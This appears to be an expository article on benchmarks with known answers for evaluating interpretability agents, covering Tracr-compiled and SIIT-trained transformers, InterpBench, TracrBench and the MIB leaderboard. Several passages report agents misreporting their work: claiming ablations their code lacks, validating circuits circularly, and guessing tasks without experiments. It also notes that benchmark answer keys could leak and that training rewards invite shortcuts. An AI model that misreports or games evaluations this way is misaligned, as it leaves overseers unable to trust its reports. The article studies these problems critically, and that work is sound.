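# Benchmarks with known answers for ranking and training interpretability agents

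## Why interpretability agents are tested on models with known answers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a network automatically, so researchers have to find out by experiment what those numbers do. In the last few years, they have begun to hand this work to interpretability agents. An interpretability agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with tools for running code, that plans and runs experiments on another model (the target model) and reports how that model works. To tell good agents from bad ones, developers commonly test them on target models whose workings are already known and score their reports against the known answer.

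### What the agents investigate

Most target models are transformers, the architecture behind modern chatbots. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both write to the stream. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, but only from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers process each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes MLP layers as transforming what the stream already holds and often as retrieving facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary,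 and these scores determine which token is likely to come next.

Since every component adds its output to the same stream, the state after layer $\ell$ is a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) An experimenter can therefore replace one term of the sum and run the rest of the computation as usual.

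Activation patching is an experiment of this kind. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts try the technique, uses two prompts about landmarks. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". A matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris". The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the internal vectors, then runs the Colosseum prompt unchanged for comparison. Next, the experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. With the layer-20 vector from the word "Tower", the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris", so that vector is evidently enough to carry the landmark's identity into the answer. If the model had still predicted "Rome", the experimenter would have had to try another layer or position.

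Researchers usually want a number as well as a changed word. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h$ stands for the vectors pasted in, and $M$ measures performance, for instance the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". Suppose the intact model puts "Rome" 5 points ahead and the patched model puts "Paris" 3 points ahead. The effect is then 5 − (−3) = 8.

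With enough such experiments, researchers can piece together a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show how this can go wrong, using an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer's MLP responds to the combination by giving "Prize" a high score. If an experimenter runs the model on random words and pastes in activations from the "Nobel Peace" run, the neuron's output restores "Prize", but the head's output alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. If the experimenter instead starts with the "Nobel Peace" run and pastes in activations from the random words, replacing either part's output destroys the answer. The first experiment finds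 parts that are sufficient to restore the answer, while the second finds parts that are necessary for it, so a researcher who ran only the first would report a circuit that includes the neuron but not the head.

### What an agent does in a session

An agent has to get this sort of reasoning right repeatedly, without supervision. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE. HyVE receives an already located circuit and a few example inputs and outputs, and has to explain what each component does. One of its targets is a two-layer transformer that computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter x. For the input "c, x, a", the transformer outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3.

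HyVE first writes and runs code to observe a component, here the first layer's MLP. The MLP's output differs in size between x tokens and other tokens, so HyVE hypothesizes that the MLP detects x. It tests this by patching. It swaps the MLP's output between x tokens and other tokens, in both directions, and checks whether the fractions change as if the letters had changed. If the result supports the hypothesis, HyVE moves on to the next component. Otherwise it adds the refuted hypothesis to the prompt and tries a new one, for at most three rounds. Finally, it writes a short description of each component's role and a description of the whole task.

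Other agents choose their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.1 did this with four tools, averaging about 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. At that rate, a report on the paper's largest circuit, which had 64 attention heads, would take about 900 tool calls. Some agents never examine the target model's internals and work only from its answers to prompts they design.

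### Why the reports are hard to check

Nobody will carefully read 900 tool calls. In the November talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an intervention on the model can test most claims. General coding agents already do such research when asked. In Tan's view, the bottleneck had therefore moved from running experiments to reviewing them and deciding whether to trust them. In Tan's examples, an agent may claim an ablation study (switching components off to see what breaks) that its code doesn't contain, and another agent "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component appeared in the list it had started from.

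Tan's group then examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by humans, in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), checking the code as well as the write-ups. Over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. Human experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project but missed 51 issues that an automated checker found.

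All this effort mostly establishes whether the work was sound. A report can rest on code that runs, numbers that replicate and a sensible plan, and still explain the model wrongly. An ordinarily trained model has no known correct explanation to check the report against. Barez and colleagues recount how experts studied tiny networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements, like addition on a clock face. One team published an explanation in 2023. A second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a replacement, and in 2025 a third showed that both accounts were incomplete.

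Agents can be graded against human experts' published findings, but those findings can be wrong. Haklay and colleagues tried this with six published circuit analyses and became wary of the method. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before. Over 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that disagreed with the label would lose points even though it might be right. Agents may also recall published answers instead of working them out. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads in a famous GPT-2 circuit, and what each one does, without running anything, and it never mentioned recognising the task during its actual analysis. Using circuits that no one has published on would prevent this, but would leave the grader with no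 published answer to check against.

### The case for building the answer in

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the answer first and then building a model to match it. They can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, train a network under constraints that force it to use a chosen circuit, or teach a language model a secret rule or behaviour. They then give the agent the model without telling it the answer.

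The main advantage of known answers is that an agent's work can be scored exactly. AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark on which Khan and colleagues tested HyVE, contains 84 small transformers with 163 components, and each component traces back to a variable in the program the model came from. The agent picks one of five role labels for each component, and the label is checked against the known answer. Free-text descriptions are harder to score and need a judge. The circuits are also obscure enough that an agent probably can't recite them from memory. Khan and colleagues dropped two tasks based on the well-known GPT-2 circuit because an agent might recite it.

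Such tests are also easy to repeat. Agents built on language models give different reports from one run to the next, so a fair comparison takes many runs. At 2.2 expert hours per report, hardly anyone could have experts evaluate them all. A stored answer can be reused for every run without more expert time, and next year's agent can take exactly the same test. Barez and colleagues accordingly list tests on mechanisms with known explanations among their safeguards for automated interpretability, together with published error rates.

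### Four uses of a score

How reliable a benchmark score has to be depends on how people use it. The least demanding use is to weed out agents that don't work at all, which only requires broken agents to score clearly below working ones. HyVE described the task correctly for 25 per cent of the circuits when it ran on Qwen-3-Coder, an open-weight model, compared with 63 to 83 per cent when it ran on three proprietary models. Almost any reasonable benchmark would show a gap that large.

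Ranking requires more of a score, because it has to order agents that all basically work. On the same benchmark, the top agent depended on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at labelling components (79 per cent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76), while Gemini did best at describing tasks (83 per cent, with Claude at 75).

A developer might also use the benchmark to search for a better agent, generating two hundred versions with different prompts, tools and workflows and keeping the top scorer. Because the scores are noisy, the top score is partly luck. A version can also score higher by fitting the benchmark's quirks, for example by assuming that every target model does a short counting or sorting task. To be useful for this search, the score has to track skill even in designs that the benchmark's makers didn't anticipate.

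The most demanding use of a benchmark score is as a training reward. Training adjusts the agent's weights over many attempts to favour whatever scored well, so a shortcut that earns points will become more common. Such shortcuts already exist. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the tasks correctly about 77 per cent of the time, as often as HyVE running on the same language model. But it ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the target model. A reward for the task description would score a lucky guess as highly as a conclusion reached by experiment. Barez and colleagues warn of feedback loops of this sort, in which automated systems saturate an interpretability metric without improving anyone's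 understanding of models.

Ranking, search and training all make the score a selection signal: it decides which agents survive, and so what future agents will be like.

### Whether built models resemble natural ones

The main worry is that mechanisms built to have known answers may be unlike those that ordinary training produces. Circuits in AgenticInterpBench have about two components on average and never more than ten. Khan and colleagues call them smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many natural circuits. Natural models also contain backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads that stay inactive until an experimenter disables the head that normally performs their function. The backups then make up for perhaps 70 per cent of what was lost, so the disabled head looks less important than it was. An agent that has only worked on simple circuits has had little reason to learn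 to suspect that backups are present.

A more basic difference is that a compiled model has a complete explanation in human terms, because it was made from a human-readable program. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit in a natural model typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour, and some of the model's concepts may have no natural human description. Part of the skill that matters on real models may be recognising when no complete explanation in human terms exists, and a benchmark can't test that skill if all its models have one.

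This worry matters little when a benchmark is used to set a floor, since an agent that can't explain two components is unlikely to cope with sixty. It matters much more for the other uses, and most for training, where the agent learns its habits from the benchmark itself. The value of these benchmarks therefore depends on whether better scores mean better answers about real frontier models. This is hard to measure because it requires trustworthy answers about real models, and people built the benchmarks because such answers are scarce.

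A small trial by Khan and colleagues gives some reason not to assume that benchmark rankings hold on ordinarily trained models. They ran HyVE on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in one such model, Llama-3-8B, after working out reference roles for the components by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored highest on component descriptions in the benchmark, with 0.59 out of 1, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.58 and well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.46. On the Llama circuit, human raters marked eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had often mistaken signals that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components from one circuit are far too few to show that the benchmark ranks agents wrongly, and Llama-3-8B is far less capable than frontier models.

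## Building transformers around a known circuit

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers, each of which began as a short program in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations all correspond to things a transformer can do. A compiler called Tracr turned each program into a transformer's weights. Training then produced a second transformer that should follow the same program but has more ordinary-looking weights. The known answer comes from the original program, so it is accurate only to the extent that the final transformer still follows that program.

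### Writing the program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program works on sequences of the same length as its input. It starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. Like MLP layers, element-wise operations change each entry independently of the others, so `indices + 1` turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3.

A program needs `select` and `aggregate` to move information between positions. Together they do the job of an attention head. `select` compares every position with every other and records which pairs satisfy a given rule. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions selected for it.

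The running fraction of x tokens, which HyVE had to explain in the example above, takes three lines. The program's name is frac_prevs.

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "c, x, a", the first line flags each x and gives (0, 1, 0). The second line makes each position select itself and everything before it. In the matrix below, each row is a position and the 1s mark what it selects. The third line averages the flags that each row selects:

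$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\text{applied to}\; (0, 1, 0) \;\text{gives}\; \left(\tfrac{0}{1},\ \tfrac{0+1}{2},\ \tfrac{0+1+0}{3}\right) = \left(0,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac13\right)$$

RASP leaves out whatever a transformer can't do. For example, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programmers can also only use it for tasks they can spell out. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and people instead write programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching brackets.

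### Compiling it into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described how their compiler turns such a program into weights. It takes six steps, which look like this for frac_prevs:

1. Tracr draws the program as a graph, with an arrow wherever one operation uses another's result. `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` lead to `frac_prevs`.
2. It works out which values each result can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed, so the list is finite. With inputs of up to three letters, the output can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
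3. It translates each operation separately. An element-wise operation becomes an MLP, which works as a lookup table or, for numerical values, approximates the function piece by piece. A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that every result is ready before another block needs it. The MLP that flags x goes into the first layer and the averaging head into the second. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP, so the first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP have nothing to do.
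5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use. The frac_prevs model that Lindner and colleagues show has a stream 14 numbers wide. Twelve hold the embedded input, one holds the flag and one holds the fraction.
6. It assembles everything into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

The averaging head needs a trick, because real attention has no true-or-false selection. A head gives every position a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

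$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

By default, Tracr scales the scores so that selected positions get 100 and the others 0. At the second position of "c, x, a", the scores are 100, 100 and 0. The first two weights are then almost exactly 1/2, and the third is around $10^{-44}$. The head averages the flags 0 and 1 and writes 1/2 into the stream. The weights have to add up to 1 even when a position selects nothing, so every input starts with a special token that receives the attention in that case.

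### Why compiled weights can mislead

A compiled model comes with labels for all its parts, but no ordinary training run would produce it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task, and that none of its features are in superposition.

Features are the variables that a network represents, and superposition means representing more of them than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For instance, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Reading off one feature then gives 1 when that feature is active and −1/2 when one of the others is, and an MLP can discard the negative value. This works as long as the features are rarely active together. Superposition is one reason why a single neuron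 in a language model often has no single meaning, whereas each dimension of a Tracr model's stream has exactly one meaning.

The idle blocks in the frac_prevs model consist of zeros, so an agent could find the circuit without a single causal experiment by running a script that lists the non-zero blocks. Printing the residual stream layer by layer would then come close to explaining the circuit. An agent selected or trained for such habits would score well but learn nothing useful for a natural model, where hardly any weight is exactly zero. Similarly, if developers tune a circuit-finding algorithm on a network of mostly zeros, the best settings may work badly on other networks.

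Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, similarly recommend compiled models for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since some methods might rely on properties that only real models have, in which case a good method could fail on compiled models.

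One possible remedy is to compress the compiled model's residual stream. Lindner and colleagues did this by training a matrix that maps the stream to fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The frac_prevs model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the compressed model discarded the letters a, b and c, which the task doesn't need, and stored positions in overlapping directions, as expected under superposition.

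Compression worked less well on a sorting program. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model (1 would mean the same direction). The compiled model used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model apparently encoded the position as a single number. Compression therefore made the model more realistic, but it also made part of the answer key wrong.

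### Training a network to keep the circuit

Researchers who want natural weights without losing the known answer have to make the mechanism part of the training target. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do this with interchange intervention training (IIT). An interchange intervention patches activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). In IIT, the researcher pairs each variable of a program with a part of the network, makes the same swap in both, and trains the network to match the program's output after the swap.

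A tiny example from the paper illustrates why correct outputs aren't enough. A network has to decide whether two inputs are both true, where true is 1 and false is 0. It has two hidden units, which are supposed to stand for the first and the second input:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above zero, which is correct for all four possible inputs. But swapping $h_1$ from a run on (true, false) into a run on (false, true) makes both variables in the program true, so the output should be "true". The network gets 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, giving an interchange accuracy of 81.25 per cent. A single training update on one such swap raised this to 100 per cent without changing the ordinary outputs.

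Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss over all swaps is zero, the program correctly predicts what happens when anyone swaps the paired parts. That still leaves the unpaired parts. IIT never touches them, so a network with spare attention heads can do some of the work there, and the official circuit is then incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found that this does happen. Their strict version, SIIT, also swaps the unpaired parts during training. It has three loss terms:

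$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(I(H, b, s, V),\; I(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; I(N, b, s, U)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big)$$

$H$ is the compiled transformer and $N$ is the new network. $I(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of model $M$ on base input $b$ with $V$ set to the value it has on source input $s$. $\Pi(V)$ is the part of $N$ that corresponds to $V$, $U$ is a part of $N$ with no counterpart in $H$, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$.

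For example, frac_prevs might be given the base input "c, x, a" and the source input "x, x, c", whose flags are (1, 1, 0). With the source's flags, the program outputs (1, 1, 2/3). The IIT loss trains the network to give the same output when its first MLP takes its activations from the source run, so that MLP has to carry the flags and the later head has to use them. The strictness loss swaps a spare head's output instead and trains the network to keep its answer at (0, 1/2, 1/3). A spare part therefore can't contribute anything that varies with the input, although it may add a constant. The behaviour loss trains the network to give the right answer when no activations are swapped.

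Gupta and colleagues gave the new networks up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually had one or two. They chose at random which heads would carry the circuit. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap always gave the right output on held-out inputs. Training usually took one to eight hours per model on one graphics processor. The collection, InterpBench, contains 86 models, 84 of them from RASP programs.

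### Whether the circuit survived

Gupta and colleagues checked the result by swapping each component's activations and counting how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any component of the circuit changed the output practically every time. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed it in at most 4 per cent of cases, except in the frac_prevs model, where the figure for one component was 9 per cent. Networks trained with plain IIT did much worse, with many components outside the circuit affecting the output.

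The circuits also passed when Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activation with its average over many inputs. Replacing it with zero gave less clear results. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75 per cent of the time. Many researchers distrust the zero test because it can put a network into states it never enters by itself. Gupta and colleagues mention this, but they also concede that their circuits may not be entirely true.

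The worst result came from replacing all the spare parts with their averages at once. The 14 models that choose between categories kept between 63 and 100 per cent of their accuracy. The frac_prevs model kept none, as no output was within 0.05 of the correct value. With a tolerance of 0.25, 84 per cent of its outputs pass, but this is weak evidence that the model still works, because the correct answers 1/2 and 1/3 are only 0.17 apart.

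Gupta and colleagues reply that disabling many parts together can disrupt any network, including natural ones. Another likely cause is that training had swapped only one spare part at a time, so it did not penalise effects that appear when several change together. For the 69 models they added later, they swapped a random half of the spare parts together to keep those parts from acting as backups for one another.

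An agent that ran the joint experiment on the frac_prevs model could reasonably report that something outside the official circuit contributes to the answer, and it would lose points for saying so. The answer key is reliable for the interventions used in training but less reliable for others.

### How natural the trained models are

The SIIT models' weights look much more natural than the Tracr models' weights. Gupta and colleagues compared the frac_prevs models with a transformer trained on the same task in the ordinary way. The KL divergence between the weight distributions, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. They also removed the parts that a circuit-finding algorithm judged unimportant, at various thresholds, and tracked how accuracy fell. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinarily trained models' accuracy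 was 0.80 for the SIIT models and 0.57 for the Tracr models.

Both measures are rough. A histogram of weights doesn't show how the weights are arranged, and the natural models in the comparison were also tiny networks trained on toy tasks. Superposition is still missing, because a model that performs a single task has too few features to need it. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), who applied machine learning on graphs to these models in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, add that the models have no normalisation layers. Typical transformers rescale the stream before every component reads from it, which makes the connections between components harder to analyse. So SIIT removes the telltale zeros, but the networks it gives an agent to study are still much tidier than a language model.

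Networks seem able to learn circuits like this one on their own, at least for small algorithmic tasks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed the compilation process, extracting RASP programs from small trained transformers. They often recovered a simple program when the transformer could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. This makes frac_prevs a plausible example of what a small transformer might learn, though it is little evidence of how a large model writes an essay. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) tries to make the setting more realistic by distilling compiled algorithms into a pre-trained language model, where the known mechanism is surrounded by ordinary ones.

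### Testing circuit-discovery methods in 2024

InterpBench was first used to compare algorithms for circuit localization. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards through the network, patching each connection and removing those that hardly affect the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A variant with integrated gradients averages several such estimates. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as many components or connections as it can without spoiling the output.

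Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC matched or beat the other methods on the 16 main models. The middle column below gives the probability that a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score from the other method, with ties counting as half.

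| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The first two differences are clear. The last is very small, and with ten pairs of methods to compare, a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence.

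An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that humans had worked out, found ACDC and subnetwork probing on components about equally good. Tests on models with known circuits could distinguish them. Gupta and colleagues also show why the human-derived circuits were a poor basis for comparison. In GPT-2, some components outside the famous published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. One MLP that the original analysis hadn't studied changed the output in 99.9 per cent of swaps.

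However, Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients, so they may have done worse partly because of how the test models were made. Lindner and colleagues raised this possibility, that a method can fail on built models and still work on natural ones. The 2024 ranking therefore may not carry over to natural models.

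Newer methods score close to the maximum. Tan and colleagues trained a network on some of the known circuits to predict others. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out models was 0.946, and another method they adapted, which never sees a true circuit, reached 0.950. Medians this high leave limited room to tell strong methods apart by localization on these models.

### The supply of new models

Anyone who selects agents on a benchmark needs a steady supply of new test models, or the winner may just be the version that best fits the old ones. Answers can also leak. For example, InterpBench stores the list of true connections in a public file next to each model, and an agent with internet access could download it.

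Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to have language models write the programs. Their benchmark, TracrBench, contains 121 programs, each with its compiled transformer. A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of them correctly, and people wrote the other 72. In a fuller test on 101 tasks, GPT-4-turbo saw 20 example programs and had five attempts per task. It solved 57, mostly easy ones. When it could write in Python instead, it solved 96 per cent.

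The check for correctness was automatic. A program had to run without errors, match a Python version on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile. The compiled transformer then had to give the right outputs for the same 1,000 inputs. A developer can therefore let a model keep generating programs and discard those that fail.

The 2024 figure is surely out of date, though there seems to be no published rerun with current models. Thurnherr and Scheurer blamed the poor result on how little RASP the models had seen in training and expected it to improve with general ability, and models have since become much better at coding. A developer can also generate programs without a language model by combining basic operations at random, as others have done to produce large numbers of them. According to Thurnherr and Scheurer, these programs are often hard to decipher and don't resemble realistic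 algorithms, which makes them poorly suited to testing explanations.

Training is probably the harder part now. Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 TracrBench programs to enlarge InterpBench. For 21 of them, the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. InterpBench had already used 59 TracrBench programs, so these 30 may have been harder than average. Even so, with a success rate of about one in four, a new semi-synthetic model is much harder to produce than a new program.

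The existing collection is also less varied than it looks. Tan and colleagues found that, of InterpBench's 84 RASP-derived models, one is defective and 48 have the same circuit as one of eight others. Most of these repeats probably come from the many tasks that apply a single function, such as a sine, a cube or a square root, to each number. The repeats are the same test of circuit localization, but they keep some value for testing explanation, because an agent still has to find out which function the MLP computes. Tan and colleagues then grouped the remaining models, together with their eight new ones, by similarity of program, behaviour and circuit, and kept 23 unrelated groups. Testing two agents on all 84 models therefore gives a developer much less independent evidence about which is better than the number 84 suggests.

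## Standardized tasks on ordinarily trained models

Researchers can score claims about an ordinarily trained model without an answer key, as long as each claim has a measurable consequence. Suppose a method identifies 2 per cent of a model's connections as the circuit for some task. If the method is right, the model should still do the task after an experimenter overwrites the activations everywhere else. Researchers can repeat the experiment with circuits from other methods, using the same model and inputs, and rank the methods by how well the model still does the task.

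*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), turned standardized tasks into a public competition. It has one track for locating circuits and another for locating single variables, each with its own leaderboard.

### Tasks, input pairs and ranked edges

The circuit track covers four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the arithmetic task, it adds and subtracts numbers with up to two digits. The third task consists of multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box, and the fourth uses grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge dataset. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because hardly anyone had.

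The target models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Tasks that a model can't do are excluded for that model, so GPT-2, which gets 3 per cent of the science questions right, is used only with IOI. This leaves twelve combinations of model and task.

MIB pairs each input with a counterfactual input. For a multiple-choice question, the counterfactual might list the same options in a different order, so that another letter is correct. The experimenter runs the original question but patches in activations from the counterfactual everywhere outside the proposed circuit. This pushes the model towards the counterfactual's answer, but a good circuit keeps it on the original one. The choice of counterfactual largely determines what the test measures. If an IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit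 only has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is easier than producing the right name unaided. MIB therefore fixes the pairs for everyone.

A method gives an importance score to every edge, or connection from one component to a later one. The evaluation then uses the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1 per cent of edges to all of them. Entrants can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses a private test set, whose IOI sentences contain names and objects that the public ones don't. The entries described below are algorithms, but an agent could compete in the same way, by ranking the edges itself or by inventing a better algorithm for ranking them.

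### Faithfulness and its two summaries

MIB measures each circuit by its faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the partner's answer. $N$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit overwritten, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component overwritten. Suppose the original answer is "Mary", and $m$ is 4 for the intact model, −2 for the fully overwritten model, and 2.5 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75.

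A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the intact model does, but 1 isn't the maximum. Models contain components that work against the right answer, such as attention heads in GPT-2 that lower the score of the correct name, and a circuit that omits them can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model. Faithfulness can also be negative. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists 59 circuits found by edge attribution patching, four of which have a faithfulness of zero or below on the data used to find them.

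Researchers use faithfulness for two purposes: to find the parts that help with a task, and to find every part that affects it, for better or worse. Mueller and colleagues consider both legitimate and give each its own summary score. With $C_k$ as the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

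CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. MIB approximates both areas by measuring faithfulness at the ten sizes and joining the points with straight lines.

The two scores can disagree about which ranking is better. The numbers in this example are invented, and it uses only three circuit sizes.

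| Invented example | f at 10% of edges | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Ranking B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 0.48 |

For ranking B, the areas are:

$$\text{CPR} = 0.4 \cdot \tfrac{0.4 + 1.8}{2} + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1.8 + 1.0}{2} = 0.44 + 0.70 = 1.14$$

$$\text{CMD} = 0.4 \cdot \tfrac{0.6 + 0.8}{2} + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{0.8 + 0}{2} = 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.48$$

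B scores better on CPR because its middle circuit leaves out the edges that oppose the right answer. A's circuits behave almost exactly like the model, so A scores better on CMD. Someone who wants to know what pushes the model towards the right answer may prefer B. But B would be a poor guide to what sometimes pushes it away from that answer, because B ranks the responsible edges last.

### Which methods won

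In the original comparison, the best method on average was EAP-IG-inputs, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across tasks and models, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random rankings, so the method does find edges that matter.

Exact patching, which the gradient methods approximate, did surprisingly badly. It had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. This can't fully explain the poor results, though, since a method that learns which edges to keep by removing many together didn't score best either.

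Researchers then tried to beat these baselines in a shared task at BlackboxNLP 2025, a workshop on interpreting language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, built an ensemble of existing methods by averaging the edge scores from three gradient methods with those from edge pruning. Edge pruning trains a mask over the edges, and they started it from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. On the private test set, the ensemble raised the average CPR over three combinations of model and task from 1.59 to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. They tuned the edge-pruning settings directly on the benchmark's own scores, by minimising CMD minus CPR on validation data.

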